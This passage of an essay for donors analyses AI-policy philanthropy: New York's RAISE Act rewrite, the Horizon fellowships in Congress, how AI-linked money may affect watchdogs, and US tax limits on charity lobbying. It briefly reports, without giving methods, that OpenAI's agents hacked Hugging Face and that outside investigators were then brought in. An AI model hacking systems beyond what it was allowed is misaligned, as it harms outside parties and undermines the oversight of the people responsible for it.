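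In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with wording nearly identical to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislative leaders won back some of their provisions, City & State New York (2025) reported. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, but accepted California's narrower definition of an incident. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the condition that legislators amend it.

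The American Prospect linked the rewrite to fundraisers that technology interests had held for Hochul in the preceding weeks. Industry groups had been pressing her. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year, so the lobbying explanation passes a hoop test. But Bores had also co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul that raised nearly $250,000. If both sides were raising money for her, the fundraisers don't show which side persuaded her.

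Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Copying California's wording is consistent with that aim, but the industry wanted it too. The most useful evidence comes from unnamed sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, who said her changes went beyond what the state's main technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had sought. The lobby preferred some of the original bill's language. This weakens the claim that she simply gave local lobbyists what they asked for, though national groups may have asked for more. Gounardes said he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach.

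The bill's sponsors nevertheless announced a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which did not mention the promised amendments. A donor who relied on it would have recorded a success for a bill that was about to lose its ban on unsafe releases and have its maximum fines cut by nine-tenths.

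The two laws also affect each other's cases for impact. People credit SB 53 with inspiring other states, but it also gave Hochul a weaker text to copy. Without it, she might have signed something stronger or vetoed the bill. The sponsors of SB 53 could not have known this when they wrote their theory of change, which supports Teles and Schmitt's point about plans and shows why the last steps of a theory of change need to be reassessed after a law passes.

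### When critics read the theory of change

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators leading the chamber's work on AI each had such a fellow, and a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared this network would draw Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

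Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy incubated. Donors had seen the same facts as a promising theory of change, in which Horizon trains technical experts, government offices take them on, and policy improves. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, recommends the institute as one whose work can grow and links to a list of fellows' accomplishments.

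Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that former employees of AI companies are sometimes among those companies' sharpest critics.

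These rules make it harder for a donor to give a fellow instructions. They do less to limit a subtler influence, since whoever runs a fellowship chooses which experts Congress meets. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and it could make that claim more credible by having people with different views of AI risk help select them.

By 2025, criticism was also coming from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. A watchdog at the Project on Government Oversight called such placements a conflict of interest.

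The Banks example is weak evidence of Horizon's influence, because a senator who already cares about chips is more likely to want a fellow who understands them, and the bill might have appeared anyway. The same caution applies when a fellow's office does something Horizon's supporters like. The charge of secrecy is also weaker than it was, since the newspaper took some of its evidence from profiles on Horizon's website. The newspaper counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

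In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, extended the charge to the whole field in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which says that effective altruists and people connected with Anthropic use "front groups, captive think tanks" and fellowships to promote regulation hostile to the Trump administration. Donors have promised but not yet given about 86 per cent of the $43 billion. The group also quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accusing Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture", meaning that it shapes rules to its own advantage.

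SB 53 offers mixed evidence for that accusation. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. But the heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that the bill left out smaller developers with dangerous models. A law meant to protect the largest companies from competition would probably have covered those developers.

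The 2023 critics thought Horizon's fellows would help AI companies avoid regulation, while Bull Moose thinks they help impose it. Both assume that placing people in government influences policy, but Horizon's donors have not been able to show that it does.

Bull Moose's most awkward point for grantees is its calculation that 99.8 per cent of these donors' political giving went to Democrats. Republican offices may distrust a grantee's money even if the grantee is scrupulously neutral. A grantee whose theory of change depends on votes from both parties should identify this as a risk and say how it will address it.

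Critics who object to private influence on AI policy have at least as much reason to look at the industry. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million and campaigned against Bores's run for Congress. That money is easier to trace than a network of grants, but both are meant to change who makes decisions about AI and what they decide.

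### Can AI money pay for scrutiny of AI companies?

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Stan warns that as more philanthropic money comes from AI fortunes, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices.

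The share price may matter less than the number of donors. Suppose people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares provide half of a watchdog's income. If its report on a dangerous model lowers the share price by 10 per cent and these donors cut their giving in proportion, the watchdog loses 5 per cent of its income. If the report offends them and they stop giving, it loses half. Even without a threat, a watchdog may notice this risk and choose to study a different company.

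How the money arrives also matters. Anthropic employees who give separately may disagree with each other and with their employer. The company's public benefit fund, by contrast, will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Unlike a foundation, it won't have to give away a minimum share of its wealth each year or make its tax returns public. In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University points out that the company keeps control of decisions and that transparency is voluntary, though Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does. A group that audits Anthropic should be much more reluctant to take money from the fund than from a former employee.

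METR refuses donations from staff at frontier AI companies. This is the clearest safeguard, but few groups could afford to do the same if those staff become the field's main donors. A group could instead cap the share of its budget that comes from any one company's staff and founders, publish the cap, and keep enough in reserve to continue operating if those donors leave. It could also let someone with no link to the donors decide which companies it examines.

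Small donors would help because losing any one of them would do little damage. But at the average gift to Longview's public fund in 2025, about $690, matching Redwood's grant would take some 52,000 people. Government money could cover sums like that, and it wouldn't disappear if AI shares crashed. It would carry political risk, though, particularly in the United States. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the White House has sharply criticised effective altruism. A watchdog with some money from each source would be harder for either a company or a government to silence.

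### What tax law lets charities pay for

American tax law also affects which theories of change donors can fund. Most charities are registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and donors can deduct gifts to them from their taxable income. In return, these charities can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, meaning attempts to influence particular legislation.

If a charity chooses the clearer of the two legal tests, it can spend 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, with total lobbying spending capped at $1 million a year. The policy institute, with its $2 million budget, could spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, including no more than $62,500 on urging the public to contact their representatives.

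The institute couldn't carry out its plan as an ordinary charity because the plan depends on persuading Congress. It could spend the remaining $1.75 million on balanced research into incident reporting, on training officials, or on advising agencies about regulations, none of which counts as lobbying. Private foundations face tighter rules. They can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, but they pay a penalty tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying.

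A group registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby for its cause without these limits, but donors can't deduct their gifts. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, giving $1 million to a charity costs $650,000, while giving it to a lobbying group costs the full $1 million. The lobbying group therefore has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar received to be the better choice. Open Philanthropy was partly referring to this when it told CAIP that money for lobbying was scarce. Anthropic's fund could legally pay for lobbying because of its corporate form, but the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

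The rules therefore favour research, training and fellowships, whose effects on policy are hardest to trace. They may also make the field look more secretive than it is. Professional lobbyists in Washington generally have to register and name their clients, but a charity that trains a Senate aide has no such duty. The charity could voluntarily publish much of the same information, including where each fellow works, who pays the salary and what subjects the fellow covers.

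The policy institute could set up two organisations with separate accounts, a charity for the research and a 501(c)(4) group for the lobbying. Each would need its own donors, and the charity couldn't secretly fund the lobbying. If the lobbying group raised only $100,000, the institute would have plenty of evidence for its rule but hardly anyone to take it to Congress. A donor should ask which organisation will receive the gift, because that determines which steps of the plan the money can pay for.
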